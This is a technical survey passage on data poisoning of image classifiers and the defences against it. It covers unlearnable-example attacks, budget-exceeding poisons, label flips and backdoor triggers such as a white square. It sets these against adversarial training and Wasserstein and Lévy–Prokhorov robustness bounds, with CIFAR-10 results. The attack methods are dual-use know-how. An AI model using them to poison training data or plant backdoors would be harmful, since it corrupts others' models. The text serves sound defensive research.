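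A large budget also makes it less safe to assume that moving an input by δ leaves its correct label unchanged. In the 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues list some practical drawbacks: lower natural accuracy, a slow search for the right budget, and possibly a need for much more training data.

The theorem therefore supports using the smallest defence budget that is certain to cover the attack, but that budget does not always give the best accuracy. Against one common attack of 8/255, Zhu and colleagues got better results with a defence of 6/255 than with 8/255. The difference of 2/255 was apparently too small for the attacker to plant an easily readable pattern. Using a defence budget smaller than the attack may well produce a better classifier, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

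### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 1 compares two distributions, but a real learner has only a finite sample. Applied to that sample, the theorem bounds the average loss on the original versions of the training examples but not on new examples, a gap that Tao and colleagues list among the limitations of their work. Enlarging the ball doesn't extend the bound to new examples, because the label-preserving distance is infinite whenever the sample's class proportions differ from those of D. Even with matching proportions, as Pydi and Jog note, a W_∞ ball around a sample never contains the true distribution if the inputs are unbounded. Some probability always lies farther than ε from every sampled point. Bounds for new data need an extra term for sampling error.

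Treating the training data as a distribution also ignores their order. Tao and colleagues exclude learners that process the examples as a sequence, because an attacker could exploit the dependence between one example and the next. The inequality would still hold on the finished dataset for any classifier that training produced, but such an attacker might steer training towards a classifier with a high bound.

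Optimisation is a more serious difficulty, because nobody can calculate the adversarial risk of a large neural network exactly. The usual method, projected gradient descent, moves each input in a few small steps to increase the loss while keeping it within the budget. The loss it reaches is at most the true maximum, so the average is a lower bound on the adversarial risk. Suppose this estimate is 10%, the true adversarial risk on D̂ is 25%, and the natural risk on D is 15%. The theorem holds, since 15% is less than 25%, but a learner who treats the estimate as a guarantee would wrongly conclude that the natural risk is at most 10%. Tao and colleagues used seven such steps in their experiments and suggest certified training methods as a replacement.

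Failing to find the best classifier does less harm, because the bound holds for every classifier, including a badly trained one. If training stops at a classifier whose true bound is within τ of the lowest in the class, the earlier derivation still works with τ added to the right-hand side.

Training also replaces the count of errors with a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy. The theorem applies to cross-entropy too, but the result must then be converted into a bound on the error rate. When the classifier is wrong, it has given the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the cross-entropy bound by 0.69 therefore bounds the error rate. An adversarial cross-entropy of 0.07 guarantees an error rate of at most about 10%, while a value above 0.69 gives no guarantee because the bound exceeds 100%.

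Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the classifier with the lowest bound may not be a good one. A low bound proves that natural risk on D is low, but when the bound is high, natural risk can be either low or high. Lowering the bound can even raise the natural risk, as it does in the swapped example when the learner moves from sign(x) to the constant classifier. So disappointing results after adversarial training don't contradict the theorem. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a test accuracy of 74.5% on one poisoned dataset, 21.5% lower than with the original data.

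Natural and adversarial risk would still partly conflict if nobody had poisoned the data. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a trade-off between them that persists however much data or computing power the learner has. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that, for a certain range of attack radii, no classifier can achieve the best rate for both risks, where the rate is how fast a risk approaches its lowest possible value as the sample grows. In one case, requiring nearly the best rate for natural risk multiplies the excess adversarial risk by a factor of order n^(1/24), where n is the sample size. For a million examples, n^(1/24) is only about 1.8.

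## Does adversarial training on poisoned data restore accuracy on clean data?

Adversarial training usually restores most of the accuracy lost to a clean-label availability attack, if the attacker stays within the defender's perturbation budget. Such an attack, also called a delusive attack, makes small changes to correctly labelled training inputs, producing "unlearnable examples" that ruin a classifier's accuracy on clean data. Adversarial training rarely matches the accuracy of ordinary training on clean data, because it lowers accuracy somewhat even when the data aren't poisoned. Since 2021 researchers have built attacks that remain effective against it, several of which need a larger budget than the defender assumes.

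### Reversed and exaggerated features

Tao and colleagues explain the damage and the repair with a version of the Gaussian model from the previous section. It has one strong feature with mean y, the label, and d weak features with mean ηy, all with noise of standard deviation σ. The attacker may move each feature by 2η, which is small compared with the strong feature's mean but twice the size of a weak feature's mean.

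A single weak feature is almost worthless, but thousands of them together are informative. The best classifier for the clean data gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and every weak feature a weight of η. Its error rate is

P( N > √(1 + dη²) / σ ),

where N is a standard normal variable. With η = 0.01, σ = 1 and 10,000 weak features, this is 7.9%. The strong feature alone would give 15.9%.

If the attacker moves every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label, their averages change from ηy to −ηy. Ordinary training on the result learns to treat each weak feature as evidence for the opposite label. It still gets only 7.9% of the poisoned data wrong, but its error rate on clean data is

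P( N > (1 − dη²) / (σ√(1 + dη²)) ),

which is 50% for 10,000 weak features and 91% for 40,000.

The attacker can also exaggerate the weak features, moving them by 2η towards the correct label so that their averages become 3ηy. The poisoned data are then easier to classify than the clean data, and ordinary training relies too much on the weak features. The clean error rate becomes

P( N > (1 + 3dη²) / (σ√(1 + 9dη²)) ),

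or 10.3% in the example. This is a mild attack. With σ = 1, it never adds more than about 3.5 percentage points to the error rate, however many weak features there are. Tao and colleagues prove that reversing the weak features always does more harm than exaggerating them.

Adversarial training with a budget of 2η has to allow for every clean average within 2η of the one in the poisoned data. A reversed feature has average −ηy, so its clean average could be anything from −3ηy to ηy. The feature could therefore support either label, and the best linear classifier gives it no weight. An exaggerated feature has average 3ηy, so its clean average is between ηy and 5ηy, and it must support the correct label. The imaginary attacker subtracts 2η, which happens to leave the true value, η. The resulting classifier has a weight of 1 − 2η on the strong feature and η on each weak one, almost the same as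 the best classifier for clean data.

For 10,000 weak features, the formulas give these error rates:

| | Weak features reversed | Weak features exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, error on clean data | 50.0% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial training, error on clean data | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial training, adversarial error on poisoned data | 16.4% | 8.1% |

The bottom row is the upper bound from Theorem 1, which here is less than a percentage point above the true error. The bound would also show that the ordinary classifier trained on reversed features could have a high error on clean data, since its natural error on the poisoned data is only 7.9% but its adversarial error there is 50.6%.

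Adversarial training doesn't always restore the accuracy lost to poisoning. With reversed features, the learner's error rate is 15.9%, twice the best possible, because it ignores all the weak features. Adversarial training on clean data would also make it ignore them, since an observed average of ηy is compatible with a reversed one. So in this model, exaggerating the features helps an adversarially trained classifier, because it makes the weak features look safe enough to use.

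### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues then tried six attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network. The attacker and the defender could each change every pixel value by up to 8/255. One attack, taken from earlier work by Feng and colleagues, trains a second network to generate the noise. Four others use an ordinary classifier to find changes that make an image look more like a wrong class or more like its own class. These changes are either computed separately for each image or shared by the whole class. The sixth attack adds the same random pattern to all images of a class.

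The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in percent.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| Noise from a trained generator | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 |
| Towards a wrong class, per image | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| Towards the correct class, per image | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
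| Towards a wrong class, one pattern per class | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
| Towards the correct class, one pattern per class | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
| Random pattern for each class | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so under several of these attacks, ordinary training does about as well as guessing. The random patterns were the fastest to generate and are among the most damaging. They took a few seconds, while the trained generator took more than five days.

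With adversarial training, the worst attack lowers accuracy by 2.3 points relative to training on clean data, and two attacks seem to raise it. The Gaussian model predicts a gain when the changes make images look more like their own class, but these numbers come from single runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Adversarial training itself lowers accuracy more. Even without an attacker, it scores 9.4 points below ordinary training on clean data. FAT, a variant that trains on less extreme perturbations, reduces this loss a little. It reached 87.43% on clean data and between 84.22% and 88.98% under the six attacks.

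The middle column is a control in which the learner added random noise of up to 8/255 to each image instead of searching for the worst change. This barely helped, except against the random patterns, where accuracy was still only 27.56%. That fits the theorem, because the original image is one particular point near the poisoned one, and the average loss over random nearby points is not an upper bound on the loss at that point.

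In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), a network trained in the ordinary way fitted its poisoned training images almost perfectly, but it did as badly on the original versions of those images as on new clean ones. The originals act as adversarial examples for the network. Each one lies within the attacker's budget of a poisoned image that the network gets right, so the network must have a high adversarial error on the poisoned data, which is the error that adversarial training penalises.

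It is less clear why the poison lowers clean accuracy so much. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* supports one explanation, that the poison makes the data linearly separable and the network learns this shortcut. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) object in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that some effective poisons are no easier to separate than clean images. They also found that linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 still classify over 30% of clean test images correctly, whereas deep networks can fall to 10%. If a simple shortcut were the cause, linear classifiers should do at least as badly. They argue instead that effective poisons weaken the statistical dependence between a network's internal representations of the clean and the poisoned images. Across the poisons they compared, those that weakened this dependence more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a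 rank correlation of 0.78.

### Choosing the budget and the distance

Tao and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on the defender's budget when attacks could move each image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5. The best budget was about 0.4 against the non-random patterns shared by a class, 0.25 against changes tailored to each image, and 0.1 against random patterns. Larger budgets slightly reduced accuracy, and much smaller ones did not stop the attack.

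All of these best budgets are below 0.5, where the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem has to cover the worst poison that fits in the budget, but these attackers used shortcuts that didn't find it. A defender who knew which attack to expect could save some accuracy by using a smaller budget, but without that knowledge would be relying on the attacker to miss the worst poison.

The distance Δ also matters. Tao and colleagues show this with a dataset that stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always a zero with a car and a one with a truck. One can think of the digits as poison added to the photographs. A model trained in the ordinary way uses the digit and ignores the photograph, so its accuracy drops to about 49%, no better than guessing, when the digits are random. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 for every pixel, and it did no better.

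Tao and colleagues let the imaginary attacker change the digit's pixels over their full range but not alter the photograph. With random digits, three networks then scored between 88.6% and 91.2%. Both defences have a guarantee against the changes they allow, but a limit of 0.3 is presumably too small to turn a zero into a one, and part of that defence protects photographs that nobody altered.

### How far the guarantee lies from the measured error

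In the Gaussian example the bound was almost exact. On real images it is much looser. The simplest case is one where nobody has poisoned the data, so that D̂ = D and the bound is just the adversarial error on clean data. In their 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues measured natural and adversarial accuracy for adversarially trained networks on four image datasets, using a budget of 8/255. Converted into error rates, their results give the slack directly:

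| Dataset | Natural error | Adversarial error | Slack, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.1% | 49.5% | 43.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.8% | 53.0% | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.9% | 75.7% | 31.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50.7% | 81.5% | 30.8 |

For CIFAR-10, the theorem can't guarantee more than 47% accuracy for a network whose actual accuracy is 82%. The guarantee may be even lower, because adversarial error was estimated with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that may miss some errors.

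These errors are on test images, whereas the bound on poisoned training data would use the training images, where adversarial error is often lower because networks partly memorise them. Poisoning can also change the slack in either direction. But if the adversarial error on poisoned CIFAR-10 is close to 50%, the theorem doesn't explain why the networks in the six-attack experiment recovered to 83% accuracy or more, because the bound would also hold if they had recovered to only 50%.

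The bound is loose because it counts the loss at the worst point near every image. It would be tight only if the trained network misclassified the original of nearly every poisoned image that has a misclassified point within reach. But the attacker chooses the poison before training, and the points that the trained network still gets wrong are mostly not the originals.

This slack also means that an attack on CIFAR-10 could lower an adversarially trained network's accuracy by tens of percentage points without exceeding the attack's budget or contradicting the theorem.

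### Attacks within the budget

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a poisoning attack that lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 13.31 percentage points, with the attack and defence budgets both at 8/255. They report that this drop is seven times as large as the drop from earlier methods, and as large as the drop from discarding 83% of the training data.

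Earlier poisons planted a misleading pattern, which adversarial training can teach a network to ignore. Wen and colleagues' attack instead makes different classes resemble each other. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), it changes each image so that a trained network's internal representation of it moves away from the centre of its own class or towards the centre of the nearest other class. This makes the useful features less distinct, and leaves no false pattern for a network trained on the images to unlearn.

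Such an attack can do little in the Gaussian model, because a shift of 2η barely changes the strong feature. In photographs, even the features that survive adversarial training seem weak enough for a budget of 8/255 to blur them. The theorem still applies because the two budgets are equal. A network whose accuracy starts in the low 80s and falls 13 points is still well above 47%.

This attack may not harm ordinary training as well. Wen and colleagues say it makes the data less useful with or without adversarial training, but Zhu and colleagues (2026) class it as ineffective against ordinary training. Switching to ordinary training still wouldn't protect a learner, because the older poisons would work again, and Wen and colleagues show that an attacker can combine the two kinds.

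Even some older poisons noticeably reduce accuracy at equal budgets. In Tao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the poison from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* lowered the natural accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 82.17% to 77.35%. On SVHN, a similar poison of their own lowered it from 93.95% to 87.50%. Attacks of that generation can therefore reduce accuracy by more than the 2.3 points lost in the six-attack experiment.

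Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, also try to make the classes overlap. They alter images to raise the training data's Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could have on it. Adversarial training on their data achieved the 74.5% accuracy quoted in the previous section. As long as the defence budget is at least as large as the poisoning perturbation, an attack like this can reduce clean accuracy only within the slack in the bound.

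Their proof is weaker than the title suggests. It concerns an estimate of the lowest possible error (the Bayes error) on the poisoned data, and a classifier can be more accurate on the clean data. A higher Bayes error necessarily raises the lowest bound that Theorem 1 can give, since adversarial error on D̂ is never below the Bayes error of D̂. So the attacker can provably weaken the learner's guarantee, but the loss of accuracy on clean data is an experimental result.

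Zhang and colleagues' poison lowered accuracy even when half the training data was clean, which is striking because most poisons stop working once the learner has enough clean data. Ordinary training on the clean half of CIFAR-10 alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half raised accuracy to 92.51% when it carried an older poison, but lowered it to 69.68% when it carried Zhang and colleagues' poison.

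### Attacks that exceed the budget

A more straightforward way to defeat adversarial training is to move the images farther than the defender allows for. Fu, He and colleagues (2022) built a poison for this case in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*. They start from error-minimising noise, an earlier method that makes training images so easy to classify that the network has little left to learn from them. Adversarial training defeats that method by making the images hard again, so they choose noise that keeps the training loss low even after the defender has perturbed each image.

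The attacker needs the larger budget because, if the defender's radius is at least as large as the poison's, no noise can push the training loss below its value on the original images. This follows from the same point-by-point argument that proves Theorem 1.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on data with poisons of 8/255, for several smaller defence budgets. The targeted poison makes images look like a wrong class.

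| Defence budget | No poison | Error-minimising noise | Targeted poison | Fu and colleagues' poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 | 48.16 |

None of these defence budgets meets the theorem's requirement of 8/255. A budget of 4/255 still recovers almost all the lost accuracy against the two older poisons, and 1/255 is enough against the targeted poison, with a loss of only about one point on clean data. But if the attacker anticipates the smaller budget, training with 4/255 leaves the network at 48.16% accuracy, 41 points below what it reaches on clean data.

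Fu and colleagues' poison also has practical weaknesses. They crafted it with a ResNet-18, and it was even more effective against the larger ResNet-50, which reached only 40.65% accuracy. But DenseNet-121 still reached 81.48%, less than two points below its result on clean data. The attacker must also adjust the poison for the random transformations that learners routinely apply to training images. Without this adjustment, a network trained with a budget of 4/255 reached 89.41%, about the same as without poison.

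Partial poisoning was much less harmful. When Fu and colleagues poisoned 80% of the images and the defender used adversarial training at 4/255, accuracy was 88.09%. Training on the clean 20% alone would have given 79.41%, so the poisoned images still improved accuracy. The theorem's bound does not reflect this benefit, because W_∞ depends only on the largest distance any image is moved.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) went further over the defence's budget, using poison perturbations of 32/255 against adversarial training at 8/255. The method adds features of one class to images of another, always pairing the classes in the same way, so the network learns to associate features of the wrong class with the right label. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell from 85.14% to 56.52%, and accuracy under attack from 51.71% to 0.57%.

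Wang and colleagues report figures that approximate both sides of the theorem's inequality. On the poisoned training images, the network was more than 90% accurate even under attack, so its adversarial error there appeared to be below 10%. Its natural error on clean test images was 43.5%. A defender who trusted the budget of 8/255 would have inferred a bound of about 10% on natural error and been wrong by more than 30 points. Some of this gap could come from comparing training images with test images, or from an attack that missed some errors. But the bound did not apply anyway, because the original images lay up to four times as far from the poisoned ones as the defence allowed.

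The network used to craft a poison seems to matter as much as the poison's size. Wang and colleagues found that a 32/255 poison had almost no effect on adversarial training when they crafted it with an ordinarily trained network, but a substantial effect when they used an adversarially trained one. Ordinary networks rely on fragile features, which adversarial training discards along with the poison. *Stable Unlearnable Example* similarly attributes the success of Fu and colleagues' approach entirely to the robustness of the network that generates the noise. An attacker can therefore replace the slow adversarial perturbations with random ones when optimising the noise itself.

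Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that earlier poisons designed to survive adversarial training work only when the defence budget is less than half the poison budget. This roughly agrees with Fu and colleagues' results, but not with those of Wen and colleagues, whose attack works when the two budgets are equal. Zhu and colleagues' own poison lowered accuracy more than the earlier ones did at defence budgets of 2/255, 6/255 and 8/255. If the poison budget is the usual 8/255, the theorem would cover only the defence budget of 8/255.

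### Attacks on robustness

Some attackers aim to raise adversarial risk on clean data rather than lower natural accuracy. Tao and colleagues (2022) introduced "stability attacks", which poison the training data so that the trained network is easy to fool at test time. Theorem 1 doesn't bound adversarial risk on clean data at a defence budget of ε, so these attacks can succeed without exceeding the budget or exploiting slack in the bound.

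The poison exaggerates features that are useful but fragile. As in the Gaussian model, the adversarially trained network then relies on these features because they appear robust during training. With both budgets at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. The same happened on the other three datasets, including SVHN, where natural accuracy rose by two points and accuracy under attack fell by fifteen. Someone who tested the network only on clean images would see unusually good accuracy and miss the loss of robustness.

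Ordinary precautions helped only a little. The best of the four that Tao and colleagues tried, blurring the training images, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.07%. A larger defence budget worked better. The general rule of 2ε would call for 16/255 here, but 14/255 gave the best results for standard adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was then 48.63%, slightly higher than for the network trained on clean data with 8/255. Natural accuracy was 80.00%, about two points lower than that network's and eight lower than with the smaller budget on the poisoned data.

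## Which kinds of poisoning fall inside a Wasserstein ball?

The attacks described so far change every training image a little. Other attacks alter only a few examples, but without limit, by replacing images, inserting new ones or changing labels. The perturbed distribution often still lies in some Wasserstein ball around the clean one, but the ball may have to be so large that the worst-case risk within it is close to 1. For each kind of attack, we therefore need to find the radius and the risk bound at that radius.

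### The radius of each attack

If the distance Δ between two CIFAR-10 images is the largest difference in any pixel value, no two images are more than 1 apart. An attacker who changes every image by at most 8/255 (about 0.031) keeps the poisoned data within 8/255 of the clean data, whatever the order of the Wasserstein distance.

If an attacker replaces a share α of the images with arbitrary images of the same classes, the replaced images move by at most 1 and the others don't move, so W_1 is at most α and W_∞ is at most 1. Replacing 3% of the images produces a smaller W_1 distance than changing all of them invisibly.

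Blanchet and colleagues describe a model for inserted points that Huber proposed in 1964, D̂ = (1 − α)D + αH, where H can be any distribution. Adding 500 images to 49,500 clean ones gives α = 1%. A transport plan can leave 99% of the clean mass in place and move the other 1% to the new images, so the radii are the same as for replacement. This requires the new images to have the same class proportions as the clean ones, because otherwise the label-preserving distance is infinite.

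Relabelling one cat as a dog also changes the proportions. If the attacker also relabels a dog as a cat, this restores the original proportions. The result is the same as if the two images had swapped places, so W_∞ is at most the distance between the two images.

We can bring every relabelling into a ball by adding a finite constant κ to the distance between two examples whenever their labels differ. Relabelling a share α of the examples then moves the data distribution by at most ακ in W_1 and at most κ in W_∞.

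To plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, an attacker adds a pattern such as a small white square to some training images and gives them a wrong label, so that the trained classifier will assign that label to any image with the square. If the square changes some pixel values by up to 1, the radius is at most α(1 + κ) in W_1 and 1 + κ in W_∞.

The table gives these limits for α = 1% and κ = 1. They follow from the definition of W_p, but in particular cases another transport plan may give a smaller upper bound on W_p.

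| Poisoning | W_1 at most | W_∞ at most |
|---|---|---|
| Every image moved by up to 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 1% of images replaced within their classes | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1% inserted, in the original class proportions | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1% of labels changed | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1% of images given a trigger and a new label | 0.02 | 2 |

A W_∞ ball of radius 1 is useless here. The hypothetical attacker can turn any image into any other, so every classifier that uses at least two labels has an adversarial error of 100%.

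The W_1 radii look much better, but a small radius doesn't guarantee a small bound. W_1 limits the average distance moved, so a ball that allows a few long moves also allows many short ones. Suppose a classifier gets all the poisoned images right, but each image is 4/255 away from an input the classifier would get wrong. With an average budget of 0.01, the imaginary attacker can move 64% of the images that far, so the bound is 64%, even though the real attacker replaced only 1% of the images.

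### What a price on labels does to the bound

Under W_∞, the effect of assigning a finite distance κ to a label change depends on the ball's radius. If the radius is below κ, the ball contains no relabelled data, and the worst-case risk is the same as if κ were infinite. If the radius is κ or more, the imaginary attacker can change every label. The bound is then uninformative, because every classifier has a worst-case error of 100%, even one that ignores its input.

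Under W_1, the price determines how the imaginary attacker can spend the budget. Suppose the real attacker moves every image by up to 0.031 and also relabels 1% of them. The radius has to be 0.031 + 0.01κ, and the whole of it can go on labels or on moving images:

| Price κ | Radius needed | Labels the imaginary attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.041 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.131 | 1.3% |

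A high κ brings the last column close to the true 1%, but it also raises the radius to 0.131, which lets the hypothetical attacker move images, on average, more than four times as far as the real one did. No value of κ gets both the last column and the amount of image movement right. If the attacker changes only labels, a low κ works well, because the radius shrinks along with κ and leaves the hypothetical attacker almost no room to move images. The bound then approaches the error on the poisoned data plus α.

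### Who moves first

Distributionally robust optimization prepares for changes that come after the learner's choice, whereas a poisoner acts before it. Blanchet and colleagues write the two games with the minimum and the maximum in opposite orders. In simplified form they are

learner first: min over f of max over Q near D of R_nat(f, Q)

attacker first: max over D̂ near D of min over learning rules of R_nat(f_D̂, D),

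where f_D̂ is the classifier that the learning rule produces from D̂. Whoever moves second has an advantage. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* notes that a poisoner doesn't know which model the learner will select. In the two-level problem that Tao and colleagues set out, the attacker prepares for ordinary training, and a learner who switches to adversarial training makes that preparation partly worthless.

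The second formula is only a sketch, since a learner who knew D could ignore the data. A real learner sees D̂ and has to consider every clean distribution that could have led to it. The learner can be optimistic or pessimistic about which of these is the true one, and the choice can matter a great deal.

Suppose a learner has ten measurements that must lie between 0 and 100. Nine are 0 and one is 100, and the learner knows that an attacker may have replaced one of them. The learner wants the number with the smallest average squared distance from the clean measurements. The average of the observed measurements is 10. An optimistic learner assumes the clean dataset is the possible one that is easiest to fit, so it changes the 100 to a 0 and answers 0. A pessimistic learner prepares for the possible clean dataset that is hardest to fit. For any answer below 50, that dataset has a second 100,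 and the best answer for it is 20.

The optimist is exactly right if the 100 is fake and the true value was 0, and the pessimist is exactly right if the attacker replaced a second 100 with a 0. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which case holds without knowing something else about the clean data.

In robust statistics, such knowledge takes the form of assumptions about the clean data. Blanchet and colleagues consider estimating an average when the clean data have thin tails (as a normal distribution does) and an attacker has replaced a share α of them. An optimistic estimate, restricted to candidate clean distributions with similarly thin tails, has an error of order σ(α√log(1/α) + √(d/n)), where σ measures the spread, d is the number of dimensions and n is the sample size. No method can improve on this rate. Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether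 optimistic estimates work equally well against Wasserstein contamination.

Theorem 1 holds whether the learner or the opponent moves first, but the order affects how loose the bound is. The clean distribution existed before the learner chose f, but the bound allows for an opponent who picks it afterwards.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker acts before or after the sample is drawn. An "oblivious" attacker corrupts the distribution, and the learner then samples from it. An "adaptive" attacker, like the one Tao and colleagues study, sees the finished sample before corrupting it and is generally stronger.

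### Lévy–Prokhorov balls

The trouble with W_1 and W_∞ is that a single radius has to cover small shifts and wholesale replacement. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, use two numbers instead. Their distance, a variant of the Lévy–Prokhorov metric from probability theory, is the share of mass that has to travel farther than ε:

LP_ε(D, D̂) = min over plans γ of the probability that c(z, z′) > ε.

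The Lévy–Prokhorov ball contains every distribution for which the share of mass that must move farther than ε is at most α. With α = 0 it is the W_∞ ball of radius ε. With ε = 0 it is a ball in total variation, which measures how much mass differs between two distributions, regardless of how far it moved. If c is the label-preserving cost, a changed label counts as a move longer than ε, so replaced, inserted and relabelled examples all count equally toward α.

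Bennouna and Van Parys also calculate the worst case exactly. First move each input by up to ε to where the loss is largest. Then discard the share α of the data with the lowest resulting losses, and put the highest loss possible anywhere in its place. When the loss counts errors, the discarded examples are correct ones as long as any are left, so the worst-case risk is R_adv,ε(f, D̂) + α, capped at 1. This extends Theorem 1 to mixed corruption:

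R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv,ε(f, D̂) + α.

If an attacker moves every CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, replaces 1% of them and relabels another 1%, the bound is the adversarial error on the poisoned data plus two percentage points. Bennouna and Van Parys prove that no bound that holds for all corruption of this kind can be smaller.

With ε = 0, the inequality also limits what an attacker can achieve by altering only a few examples. A classifier that misclassifies half of the clean data must still misclassify at least 49% of the data after an attacker alters 1% of it. The limit does not rule out unlearnable examples when the attacker alters every image. Applying the inequality twice shows that a learner who minimises the error rate on D̂ has a natural error at most 2α above the lowest in the class. So an attacker who alters 1% of the data and raises the error by much more than 2 percentage points must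 be exploiting something else, such as a small sample or a surrogate loss that a few extreme examples can dominate.

Poisoning can also target particular inputs, as hidden triggers do. A classifier with a backdoor can have a low natural risk on D, as the inequality requires, and still fail on every image with the white square. If adding the trigger moves a test image by at most τ and leaves its correct label unchanged, the triangle inequality bounds the error on such images by R_adv,(ε+τ)(f, D̂) + α. If distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, a white square can have τ = 1, which makes the bound useless. A distance that counts changed pixels is more suitable, because a 3 × 3 square changes only 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

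### Training with a Lévy–Prokhorov ball

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, turned this worst case into a method for training networks that takes less than 6% longer than adversarial training. They randomly relabelled 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18 ten times for each α of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Allowing for poisoning lowered the test loss, especially when more labels were wrong, but setting α too high made the results worse. The training loss was an upper bound on the test loss whenever α was roughly equal to or greater than the share of wrong labels. None of the four values of α was large enough to meet that condition with 25% wrong labels. Random relabelling is also a mild test of a guarantee meant to hold against the worst attacker.

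The method needs the highest loss possible anywhere, which nobody can calculate for a large network, so it uses the highest loss in the current batch of training examples instead. It estimates the loss under the worst small perturbations with projected gradient descent. Both estimates can be too low, so the number it computes during training is not a certificate.

To account for sampling error, the two papers add a second ball, based on a divergence that compares probabilities rather than distances. The resulting bound fails with probability at most exp(−rn + C), where n is the sample size and r is the second ball's radius. Bennouna and colleagues stress that C doesn't grow with the number of weights in the network, but it does grow with the number of small balls needed to cover all possible inputs. Covering every 32 × 32 colour image to within 0.1 per pixel value takes 5^3072 balls, so for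 50,000 images the finite-sample bound gives no guarantee unless the real images occupy a far smaller set.

### Outlier-robust Wasserstein balls

If the loss is unbounded, as in regression, the Lévy–Prokhorov worst case is infinite for any α above 0. Nietert and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the clean data have limited spread, for instance a variance of at most 1 in every direction. They define the outlier-robust distance W_p^α(D̂, D) as the smallest W_p distance between D and any distribution obtained by arbitrarily changing a fraction α of D̂. They then consider only the distributions that satisfy the spread assumption and lie within ρ of D̂ in this distance.

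This lets the learner be partly optimistic. If 10% of the observed data lie extremely far out, a distribution with limited spread cannot include them all, so most must be fake. Bennouna and Van Parys do not assume limited spread, and their worst case gives more weight to the examples with the largest losses. They argue that discarding outliers is sound only if one knows something about the clean distribution, such as a bound on its variance.

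For order 1, Nietert and colleagues prove that the learner's risk exceeds that of the best decision by at most a constant times

L(ρ + √(dα)),

where L is the steepest slope of the best decision's loss and d the number of dimensions. They also show that no method can do better in general, apart from the constant. The second term can be large. With 3,072 dimensions and α = 1%, √(dα) is about 5.5, so replacing 1% of the data can do as much harm as moving every example by 5.5. (Two random clean examples with a variance of 1 in every direction are about 78 apart.) With thin tails the term falls to about 0.55, and if the best decision depends on only ten linear features of the data it is about 0.32.

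Nietert and colleagues tested their method on linear regression with ten-dimensional data. They shifted every response by 0.1, and in 10% of the examples they also multiplied the inputs by 8 and the original responses by −64. They designed this corruption so that the excess risk of ordinary Wasserstein optimization grows without limit as the multipliers increase. Their method had a low excess risk when it allowed for 10% or 20% outliers. In practice a learner may not know ρ, α or the spread, but upper bounds on all three are enough for a guarantee. Looser bounds weaken the guarantee.

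### Later work, and text

Recent papers use Lévy–Prokhorov balls in conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of answers large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) proves that every distribution in the ball can be produced by shifting the data by at most ε and then replacing a share α of it arbitrarily. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this to planning. To stay right 90% of the time when α is 2%, the planner uses the 92nd percentile of its past error scores instead of the 90th, and adds the largest change in score that a shift of ε could cause. The distribution shifts after the planner has been calibrated, so the learner moves first. By contrast, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) covers robust optimization on data that someone has already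 corrupted.

Bennouna and colleagues experimented on images, and Nietert and colleagues on small regression and classification problems. Neither group tried text, which would first require choosing a distance. Counting changed words is simple, but deleting "not" from a film review can reverse its correct label, so even a radius of one word can violate the assumption that nearby inputs share a label. Another option is to measure the distance between the vectors a language model assigns to texts, but the guarantee would then depend on that model, and texts with opposite meanings may have similar vectors.

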